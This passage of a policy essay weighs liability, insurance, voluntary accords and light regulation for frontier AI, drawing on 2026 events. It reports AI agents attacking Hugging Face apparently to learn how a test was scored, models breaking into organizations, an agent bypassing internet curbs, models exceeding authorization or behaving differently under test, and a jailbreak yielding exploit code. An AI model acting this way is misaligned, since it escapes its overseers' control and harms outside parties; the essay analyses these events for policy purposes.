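People in the first group support very different policies. Amodei and Musk run companies that build frontier models, while Yudkowsky would stop all such development worldwide. ABC News lists Musk among the technology leaders who sought more government oversight in September 2026, but such oversight could involve much less than Tegmark's system of approval.

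Trump fits his group only loosely, because he gave no numerical risk estimate and later signed the voluntary accord on safety audits. John McGinnis is a more consistent example, because he doubted that AI would take over and wanted governments to wait before writing rules.

### How rare the combination is

It is hard to find anyone who has publicly given a high risk estimate and also rejected every possible AI law. Barnett comes close, but he was open to a one-year pause if it reduced the risk enough. Maxwell Tabarrok accepts the danger and opposes AI regulation more generally, but his argument doesn't rest on a particular p(doom). The LessWrong writer who put the risk at 10% argued only against a ten-year pause.

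People with high risk estimates more often oppose particular measures than all regulation. Richard Ngo's warning about totalitarianism, for example, concerned only drastic regulation. Counting everyone who opposes a ban or licensing requirement as a supporter of zero regulation would greatly overstate how many people combine that position with a high risk estimate.

Elsey and Moss estimate from their poll that 21% of American adults opposed an FDA-style agency and 22% thought extinction at least moderately likely. If the two views were unrelated, roughly 5% of adults would hold both. The true share is probably lower, since people who hold one view seem slightly less likely to hold the other. Fewer still would combine that risk estimate with support for strict zero regulation, because some people who oppose an agency would accept a reporting law.

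### Sincere reasons

If someone's stated reason for opposing regulation is sincere, it should predict which rules she opposes. Someone who fears delay should object much less to a reporting requirement than to a ban. Someone worried about concentrated power should also object when large companies gain too much of it without the government's help.

Barnett passes this test fairly well, because he objected to long delays but not to every pause. Ball opposed licensing but supported narrower rules on biological risks, as one would expect from his reasons. But a careful lobbyist can also be consistent, so consistency doesn't prove sincerity.

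### Commercial interest

Many people in this debate would gain or lose money from regulation. Barnett wrote his 2025 essay for Mechanize, whose automation business would suffer from a long delay. But he had already argued against delay in 2024, so his views may have led him to the company rather than resulted from working there.

In 2023 OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans for the most expensive models and let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm. The company argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that AI rules should come from the federal government.

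OpenAI's September 2026 call for mandatory national rules and Anthropic's draft bill are both consistent with that last reason. They are also consistent with a wish to avoid 50 different state laws. A company can believe that national rules are better for safety and also profit from them.

Campaign donations are similarly ambiguous evidence of what donors believe about the risk, because people with very different estimates of it can want the same policy. In August 2025, technology investors and executives launched the political committee Leading the Future with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor a single national policy and oppose those who want strict state laws. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz, the firm of Marc Andreessen, who dismisses the danger of extinction. Another backer was Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, which has warned about that danger.

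Motive matters most when outsiders can't check a claim. If a company says a reporting rule would take up half its safety team's time, its financial interest is a good reason to ask for evidence. But a financial interest doesn't justify rejecting an argument that anyone can examine, such as Nora Belrose's calculation of how computing power would build up during a pause.

### Party loyalty

Party loyalty explains the behavior of some politicians better than the views of voters. ABC News reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to the White House on AI in September 2026. But Senator Josh Hawley, also a Republican, was investigating OpenAI at the time, and Trump ally Steve Bannon was due to speak at the same AI conference as Bernie Sanders.

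The Annenberg Public Policy Center describes concern about AI among voters as bipartisan. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* says the gap between the parties on AI regulation almost disappears in Annenberg's survey, compared with gaps of 65 to 76 points on most other issues. That seems too strong, because the Annenberg figures that Hendrix cites are 65% for all respondents and 53% for Republicans. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites a September 2024 YouGov poll with a similar pattern, in which 83% of Kamala Harris's supporters and 66% of Trump's wanted more regulation of the AI industry.

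Party may have more influence on whom people trust to regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats had become more likely than Republicans to doubt that the US government could regulate AI effectively. Pew conducted the survey in February 2026, when Trump was president. A Democrat could therefore fear AI, want regulation in principle and still oppose a bill giving new powers to Trump's officials.

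### Estimates that people don't act on

Some people may give a high risk estimate that doesn't affect their other views. In the Elsey and Moss poll, 22% of adults thought extinction was at least moderately likely within 50 years, but 72% worried about AI only a little or not at all in daily life. Only 4% chose AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42% chose nuclear war.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have not led to lasting public action. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to connect extinction with their own lives. The paper predates the incidents of 2026. In the NBC exit poll that November, AI mattered to many voters, though not necessarily because they feared extinction.

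Inaction can also come from low expectations of Congress. ABC News reports that lawmakers in both parties agreed that AI needed more guardrails, but that even narrow attempts at regulation had failed. Senator Rick Scott, a Republican, noted that Congress had not managed to balance a budget and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" A voter who agrees with him might fear AI greatly and still not bother to campaign for a law. Her inaction would look like indifference or opposition to regulation, even if she would welcome a good law.

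## Whether developers would be careful without new law

If governments pass no AI laws, developers will still face pressure from customers, insurers and courts, and from concern for their own reputations. Supporters of zero regulation rely on these pressures to prevent a catastrophe. Courts matter most, because they can make a company pay for harm to people who never bought anything from it. Dean Ball, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls tort liability America's "current default governance mechanism" for frontier AI.

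### How liability makes a company careful

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, explains when the threat of damages leads a company to take the right amount of care. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, supposes that a company spends an amount x on safety. The chance of an accident is then p(x), which falls as x rises, and an accident does harm worth h. The best x for society is the one that minimizes

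x + p(x) × h

The table gives an invented example in which an accident would do $1 billion of harm.

| Spending on safety | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Total cost | Company's cost if it expects to pay a fifth of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $100 million | $100 million | $20 million |
| $10 million | 4% | $40 million | $50 million | $18 million |
| $20 million | 2% | $20 million | $40 million | $24 million |
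| $40 million | 1% | $10 million | $50 million | $42 million |

The total cost to society is lowest when the company spends $20 million. Under strict liability, a company pays for every accident it causes, so it bears that whole cost itself. It therefore chooses to spend $20 million out of self-interest, and no official has to understand its business.

Courts more often apply the negligence rule, under which a company pays only if it took less than "due care". If courts set due care at $20 million, a company that spends this much owes nothing, while one that spends $10 million has an expected cost of $50 million. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) shows that both rules lead to the same level of care, provided courts can work out what due care is.

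Under the negligence rule, courts judge how carefully a company did something, but rarely whether it should have done so much of it. Shavell mentions research and development as an activity that is hard to include in the negligence standard. This gap matters for AI because a court could ask whether a developer had tested a model properly, but probably wouldn't ask whether the developer should have trained such a powerful model.

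### Harm that a company can't pay for

A company takes too little care if its victims might not sue or if it couldn't pay them in full. If q is the chance that they sue and y is the company's assets, the company minimizes

x + p(x) × q × (h or y, whichever is smaller)

The last column of the table shows a company that expects to pay only a fifth of the harm. Its cheapest choice is to spend $10 million, which leaves the chance of an accident at 4% instead of 2%. The negligence rule wouldn't help, because negligence would cost the company an expected $18 million, while due care would cost $20 million.

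Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion risks causing $100 trillion of harm. Even if it loses everything, it bears only 1% of the loss, so it would skip many precautions whose benefits to society exceed their cost. The formula also implies that the developer would take no more care to prevent a $100 trillion disaster than to prevent a $1 trillion one.

Shavell points out that customers will pay less for a product they know is dangerous, which can make a company careful even without liability. This should work well for an AI agent that deletes its users' files. But most victims of a catastrophe would not be customers of the developer that caused it. The 1% limit also still applies, because a company can lose its $1 trillion only once, whether through lost sales or lawsuits. It applies however far ahead shareholders look, so Tabarrok's argument about company foresight doesn't solve the problem.

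A disaster at one developer would also damage the reputation of the others, as the Three Mile Island accident damaged that of the nuclear industry. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that developers do too little to prevent such disasters because each would bear only part of the damage. A developer might also expect the government to rescue it. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) notes that governments can't credibly promise to let a critical industry fail.

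Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, lists four factors for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether companies can pay for the harm, whether victims will sue, and how much each system costs to run. Developers know more about their models than officials do, which favors liability, but they could not pay for a catastrophe, which favors regulation.

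In Shavell's model, it is usually best to use both liability and regulation, and the legal safety standard can then be lower than it would be under regulation alone. But if companies would pay for only a tiny share of the harm, liability adds nothing to regulation. Frontier AI seems to fit both cases, since courts can deal with most ordinary accidents, but liability gives developers very little reason to prevent a $100 trillion catastrophe. However, the model assumes that the regulator knows the average risk, which nobody does for AI.

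### Punitive damages for near misses

Economists' standard remedy for companies that often escape paying for harm is to charge them more when a court does hold them liable. Under Shavell's formula, a polluter that pays for only one in four of the harms it causes would then owe four times the harm. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, extends this reasoning to catastrophes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. He would let courts award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, for smaller accidents that are related to a possible catastrophe. The developer would then pay in advance for disasters after which nobody could collect damages.

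Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion releases a model with a flaw that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $100 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $1 billion. The flaw also has a 10% chance of causing a small accident first. If a court would add $10 billion in punitive damages after the small accident, the developer's expected cost rises by $1 billion (10% of $10 billion), which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe.

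The method works only if small accidents are much more likely than large ones. If the small accident had a 0.05% chance of happening, the court would have to award $2 trillion, twice what the developer is worth. The required award is

(chance of catastrophe × harm from catastrophe) / chance of small accident

In this example, the developer can pay only if the small accident is at least 100 times as likely as the catastrophe. Human extinction, at $10 million a life for 8 billion people, would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, so the small accident would have to be at least 80,000 times as likely as extinction. That is impossible if the risk of extinction is above 1 in 80,000. Smaller awards would still encourage caution, but no award could make the developer bear the whole risk.

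Weil accepts part of this criticism. In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the paper, he says his framework wouldn't work very well if warning accidents were rare, or if developers expected them to be. He also agrees with a reader that developers might learn to prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. To address this, he would base the award on how much the measures that would have prevented the small accident would also have reduced the larger risk.

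A court would have to estimate this, and Trout doubts it could. He expects courts to produce ad hoc estimates that vary widely, and thinks suitable small accidents might be hard to find. He also warns that damages this novel might violate the constitutional right to due process. Finally, the awards would be so unpredictable that developers might prefer to invest in lawyers rather than safety.

The estimate would be hard to make. In the case of the attack on Hugging Face, a jury would have to decide how much danger of extinction it revealed. Individual estimates of p(doom) differ by a factor of about 10,000, so awards could vary just as widely. Large awards would also give developers a reason to hide near misses, so the scheme would probably work better alongside a duty to report them.

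### Whether Weil's proposal needs new law

Weil explains that under current US law, someone harmed by AI usually has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and reasonable care doesn't include declining to build the system. Courts could change this without new legislation. They already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives, and could decide that training or releasing an unpredictable AI system is one of them. A supporter of zero regulation could accept that decision, because it would apply a general legal principle.

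It would take a much bolder court to award punitive damages based on a catastrophe that might have happened but didn't. No court has done so, and punitive damages currently require malicious or reckless behavior. Weil thinks judges have the power to make both changes, but that legislation is more likely to achieve them. Judges couldn't easily limit the changes to AI, so they would have to alter tort law as a whole. They also can't announce a rule before a suitable case arrives, and if AI advances very quickly, the first cases may come too late.

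Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for models that have more dangerous capabilities. A developer couldn't train or release a model until an insurer agreed to cover it at a price the developer could afford. The requirement would help when executives underestimate the danger or don't expect a warning accident, but only a legislature could impose it.

Other legal scholars see tort law as a "gap-filler" until governments regulate. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, instead wants liability to be the main way of governing AI. But he doesn't think existing liability law is adequate, and zero regulation would mostly rule out the changes he wants.

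### Insurers

Insurers, unlike courts, could act before an accident. They can inspect a developer, charge more for dangerous practices or refuse to cover it. But insurance also makes a company less careful, because someone else will pay for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout argues in a 2025 article that insurers' influence can outweigh this problem, especially for rare catastrophes, which overconfident founders tend to neglect.

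Insurers currently have little opportunity to make developers more careful. Trout says that existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and that they limit the payment for each claim. He concludes that the economy is "largely uninsured against catastrophic risks from advanced AI". A company can apparently buy at most about $20 billion of commercial cover, which is 0.02% of a $100 trillion loss. It is also 2% of the value of a $1 trillion developer, so insurers would have much less at stake than shareholders.

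The market for insuring smaller AI risks is developing quickly. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Some insurers now cover false answers from a chatbot or a model that becomes less accurate over time, while others are excluding AI from their ordinary policies. These findings come mostly from insurers' public statements, not from claims they have paid.

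Leung and colleagues think the most difficult new risk is the failure of a model that many businesses use. Insurers normally rely on losses being independent, so that premiums from customers who have no accident pay the claims of those who do. If one model failed everywhere, all the customers could claim at once. A catastrophe caused by a frontier model would create the same problem on a much larger scale.

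Trout wants a law that makes developers insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialized insurer that the developers own together. He doubts they would create such an insurer voluntarily. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the proposal, although he says his employer didn't pay for the research.

His 2024 proposal would have the government insure the risks that private insurers can't. Each developer would pay a fee for every large training run, based on a survey of experts about the danger. If the danger were extinction, nobody could pay out or collect, so the fee would work as a tax on risk. How the fee is calculated matters. Nuclear operators in the United States also paid for government cover, but their fee depended on the plant's maximum power, so they couldn't lower it by running the plant more safely.

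*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes another idea from nuclear power, which is to make frontier developers strictly liable for certain AI disasters up to a fixed limit and require them to carry insurance. The limit would make insurance possible, but victims or taxpayers would bear any losses above it. All of these schemes would need an AI law.

### Voluntary promises

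Many frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which explain what dangerous abilities they will test for and what safeguards they will use. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a promise to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate, but Anthropic removed the promise in February 2026. Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

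Anthropic had a reason for the change, since a careful developer that stops alone may fall behind a careless one. But the change is strong evidence against relying on voluntary promises. The old promise would have mattered most when a pause would hurt the company, and the new policy gives it up when competition is close. Anthropic could make this change without anyone else's permission.

In September, Dario Amodei also committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI, according to ANI. Evaluators with enough access could tell the public whether a developer follows its own safety policy. But evaluators may hesitate to criticize a developer that chooses them and can dismiss them.

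### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test had joined the attack. It thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI's technical report says the company did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until July 20. The attack had ended a week earlier, and Hugging Face had disclosed it on July 16.

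There were other cases. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during faulty tests that dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September. That same month, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

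In these incidents, two leading developers lost control of agents during their own tests, even though both had strong commercial and legal reasons to prevent it. None of the incidents was a catastrophe, and none shows that AI will cause one.

### Pauses and withheld models

The developers responded by pausing some training. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it also delayed until August 28 its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for doing tasks well. At the end of August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external tests of hacking abilities and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

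OpenAI's August measures didn't prevent another incident. On September 20, one of its agents contacted an outside chatbot without permission during training. OpenAI stopped that training run and then announced a pause in training its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI said it would resume only when confident that it had better safeguards.

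A few days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorized to do. This is better evidence of self-restraint than the training pauses, because OpenAI gave up a product launch and acted before the model reached the public. Anthropic had likewise withheld its Mythos model in the spring.

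But customers also don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI may have had a good commercial reason to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. That decision provides little evidence about what OpenAI would do with a model that served its customers well but endangered everyone else.

The pauses were also short compared with the delays that safety might require. A company may pause training for two weeks or two months, but refuse to pause for a year if a rival would overtake it. Anthropic's revised policy suggests that its willingness to pause depends on its rivals.

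### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to monitor their models during training and use for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. Each company also agreed to have an internal team check that the monitoring works and to submit to outside audits (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026). The accord also includes oversight by company boards (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

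These measures are sensible and resemble some of the requirements in bills before Congress. However, the accord is voluntary and unenforceable, and President Trump described it as "self-policing". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force. Legal force would make the accord a form of regulation.

The companies had agreed on a timetable by early December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they met administration officials on December 3 and accepted these deadlines:

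- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place.
- By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards and will aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

CNA doesn't report that any company had completed any of these steps nine weeks after signing, though no deadline had passed. The accord therefore isn't yet evidence that voluntary audits work. The timetable also doesn't commit companies to stop using a model that fails an audit. Each company will hire its own auditor, which creates a conflict of interest that statutory audits try to reduce.

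General law might give the accord some force. If a company falsely told the public that it was following the accord, the Federal Trade Commission might treat the claim as a deceptive practice, and investors might sue. But the company could avoid both by openly withdrawing its promise, as Anthropic did in February.

### Private incentives or fear of regulation

Developers may have paused to protect their business, or because their leaders and staff feared a catastrophe. They could still have both motives under zero regulation. They could also still fear existing law, since breaking into another company's computers can already lead to prosecution or a lawsuit.

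But developers may also have paused to avoid new laws. The government had already used export controls against Anthropic in June, and the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act followed in July. If the threat of regulation caused the restraint, supporters of zero regulation can't rely on that restraint, because their policy would remove the threat.

Developers already faced AI laws such as California's SB 53 in 2026, so the events of that year also don't show how they would behave under zero regulation.

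The timing fits both explanations. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February, when the White House was opposing even a modest state bill, and developers became more cautious in the summer, when Congress was considering new laws. Fear of regulation would explain this pattern. But the attack on Hugging Face also happened that summer, and it would have worried even a company that expected no new law.

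OpenAI's behavior in September is slight evidence that it had its own reasons to be careful. On September 14, Trump called the danger of an AI takeover a hoax, yet later that month OpenAI began its broadest pause and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. If it had feared only a new federal law, it might have relaxed after Trump's statement. However, it still faced the threat of state laws and of a different Congress after the November elections.

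The table shows what would help to separate the two explanations.

| Situation | If private incentives cause the restraint | If fear of new law causes it |
|---|---|---|
| The threat of new law disappears | Developers stay as careful as before | They become less careful |
| A developer discovers an incident that nobody outside knows about | It pauses anyway | It is more likely to continue |
| A model is useful to customers but dangerous to others | A developer concerned only with profit releases it | A developer withholds it to avoid provoking a law |

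Internal records would be especially useful for the second test. If Anthropic became more cautious after it discovered the break-ins but before it told the public, that would suggest its restraint didn't depend on political pressure. Emails and board minutes could also show whether executives discussed legislation when they decided to pause, though companies rarely publish such records unless a court or Congress demands them.

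Comparing countries could help with the first test. If developers in a country with no prospect of AI legislation paused for as long after similar incidents as developers in a country where legislation was possible, fear of regulation would be a poor explanation for the pauses. For the comparison to work, the incidents would have to be public in both countries, and the developers would have to face similar competitive pressure.

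The United States may soon provide evidence of its own. The accord's deadlines fall just before and just after Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. If the companies meet them while new laws seem likely, either explanation could be right. If Trump then blocks those laws and the companies still allow auditors to delay profitable models, that will be much better evidence that they can restrain themselves.

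## Whether regulation makes dangerous technology safer

Developers' incentives seem too weak to prevent a catastrophe, but a law might not do better. Supporters of zero regulation often argue that safety rules fail or do more harm than they prevent. Governments have regulated other dangerous technologies for decades, so there is some evidence about when that is true.

### Commercial aviation

Flying has become much safer under strict regulation. In a 2024 study of airlines worldwide, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated that a passenger's chance of dying each time they boarded a plane fell from about 1 in 350,000 between 1968 and 1977 to about 1 in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, a 39-fold drop.

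Much of this improvement came from studying accidents. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots. The US government then required large airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. It also created a confidential system, run by NASA, for pilots to report their mistakes.

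Regulation is only part of the reason flying became safer. Engines and navigation also improved, and airlines lose customers when planes crash. Regulators have also made serious mistakes. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the Federal Aviation Administration had left much of the safety certification to Boeing.

The lesson about near misses applies to AI. If agents escape from a test at one company, other companies need to know which safeguards failed. However, aviation regulators learned from hundreds of crashes, none of which threatened humanity. Their record is good evidence for incident reporting, but it provides little evidence about whether a regulator could prevent a disaster that has never happened before.

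### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the standard example of caution that backfires. Our World in Data estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, while nuclear power causes 0.03, including deaths from the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so replacing one with coal would cause about 200 more deaths each year.

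*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha, 2019) estimates that the phase-out caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. In Japan, electricity prices rose after the government shut down reactors following the Fukushima accident, and people heated their homes less. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi, 2019) attributes at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 to the higher prices.

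Both cases involve closures rather than safety standards. Strict standards can have the same effect by making reactors too expensive to build, but American utilities also stopped ordering reactors because interest rates rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly, so it is hard to say how many people died because of the standards themselves. The nuclear industry achieved its excellent safety record under heavy regulation, so that record doesn't show how safe unregulated reactors would be.

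A regulator who counts only accidents will overlook the harm done by whatever people use instead. For AI, that harm could include deaths from diseases that AI might have cured, or a catastrophe caused by a less careful developer abroad. However, researchers can measure a coal plant's pollution but can only forecast AI's cures. The worst possible reactor accident is also tiny compared with human extinction, so caution that is excessive for reactors may not be excessive for superintelligence.

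### Drug approval

Drug regulation delays new drugs but also protects patients, and researchers have tried to measure both effects. The sedative thalidomide caused birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide around 1960. The US Food and Drug Administration had delayed the drug's approval, and the United States had only 17 known cases. In 1962 Congress began requiring manufacturers to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe.

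Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation: The 1962 Drug Amendments* (1973) found that the number of new drugs fell from about 42 a year before the law to about 16 a year after it. He concluded that, on balance, the law had harmed patients as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their medicines would have.

Critics replied that innovation had also declined in Britain, which had no such law at the time, so the law could not explain the whole fall. A count of new drugs also includes drugs that don't work. When US officials reviewed 3,443 products from before 1962, they found 1,051 ineffective.

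Later evidence suggests that slow reviews were a larger problem than the tests. A 1992 law let the agency charge manufacturers fees and hire more reviewers. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They estimated that at most 56,000 years of life were lost to drugs that the agency approved in this period and later withdrew for safety reasons. This is a much stronger argument for giving a regulator enough staff than for abolishing tests.

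An AI regulator with too few experts could cause the same kind of delay. But drug trials work because a few thousand patients' reactions predict how others will react. An AI model, unlike a drug, may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. A drug also harms only people who take it, and the manufacturer can withdraw it.

### Dangerous pathogens

Research on dangerous viruses and bacteria is the closest comparison to advanced AI, because one mistake could kill people worldwide. The influenza strain that spread in 1977 was almost identical to one from the 1950s, so it probably came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. By one common estimate, it killed about 700,000 people.

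American laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must register with the government and report any theft, loss or release. In a 2012 study, Richard Henkel, Thomas Miller and Robbin Weyant counted 727 such reports between 2004 and 2010. Eleven laboratory workers became infected, but none died or infected anyone else.

That is a good record, but it doesn't show that the rules prevented a pandemic. Even if laboratories caused one once a century on average, there would be about a 93% chance of seeing none in seven years. AI regulators will have the same problem, because the absence of an extinction wouldn't show whether a law had halved the risk of one.

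Some controls also missed much of the danger. From 2014 to 2017, the US government paused funding for certain experiments that could make influenza and coronaviruses more dangerous. The pause didn't cover privately funded research. A similar rule for AI would miss almost all frontier development, which is privately funded.

International agreements can fail because governments break them. The Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 but kept a secret weapons program. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The convention had no inspections, which a ban on superintelligence would need. However, training a frontier model takes so many chips and so much electricity that it may be easier to detect than making a biological weapon.

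### What light rules could achieve

Light-touch rules for AI might slightly reduce the risk of extinction, even though they can't align a superintelligence's goals with people's. A compulsory test has a small chance of revealing a fatal flaw. Incident reports and protection for whistleblowers make it more likely that the public will hear about a frightening near miss in time to respond. Officials who already know which companies can build advanced AI could enforce a pause more quickly if a legislature ordered one.

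Most of the benefit therefore depends on stronger laws following. Light rules could make stronger ones more likely by getting politicians used to regulating AI, or less likely if politicians think they have already dealt with the problem.

Psychologists have tested the "foot in the door" technique, in which a small request is made first so that people will be more likely to agree to a larger one. Arthur Beaman and colleagues reviewed these experiments in 1983 and found mixed evidence that it works. The experiments give little support to campaigners who hope that light rules will lead to strict ones, or to opponents who fear the same, though they studied individuals rather than legislatures.

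Light rules have other drawbacks. Campaigners may spend time on them that they could have spent on something more effective, though endorsing a bill takes little time when no stronger bill is competing with it. If a company has to follow its published safety plan, it may write a vague one that is hard to break. Developers can aim for high scores on required tests without making their systems safer. Incident reporting relies on luck, because the first serious incident might be too severe to recover from.

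Security rules could do more, because a careful developer's decision not to release its best model achieves much less if spies can steal it. But protecting a model from a government's hackers would be expensive and might restrict who could work on it, so a rule requiring this might no longer be light-touch.

### The AI laws so far

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

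New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements but sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also follows the California model of published frameworks and incident reports.

The European Union requires more than California does. Since August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data. If a model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk", the provider must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Under the AI Act's timetable, the European Commission can enforce these duties from August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue, so a company with $50 billion in annual revenue could owe $1.5 billion, while California's maximum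 is $1 million per violation.

The effect of these laws is harder to establish. Most frontier developers already published safety frameworks, so the laws mainly made a voluntary practice mandatory. SB 53 was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The law doesn't require any company to make such a promise, and it allows a developer to weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

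SB 53 may also miss some of the most useful warnings. The law counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count without an injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It is therefore unclear whether the attack on Hugging Face had to be reported. Reports to the state are confidential, and California's first annual summary of them is not due until 2027.

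The best-known changes to releases in 2026, such as OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, had causes other than the new laws. None of this is evidence that the laws have made a catastrophe less likely or more likely, so opponents who predict that light rules will increase the danger can't yet cite these laws as proof.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government interrupted one release, but it used export controls rather than an AI law. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners working on cyber defense.

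According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the Commerce Department ordered the company, in a letter received at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including those it employed. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

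The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had induced Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result.

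David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, described the danger as much more serious. He claimed that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the government had acted on its own evaluation of the risk. He said such assessments were the job of another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (S&P Global, 2026).

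But Anthropic says that researchers from the same center tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is unclear why the government considered Fable 5 too dangerous to leave available. Outsiders can't settle the question without seeing the government's evaluation.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company says the classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts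 Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

### Whether the government had the power

The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. The government used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a license for certain exports and takes effect immediately, without public consultation.

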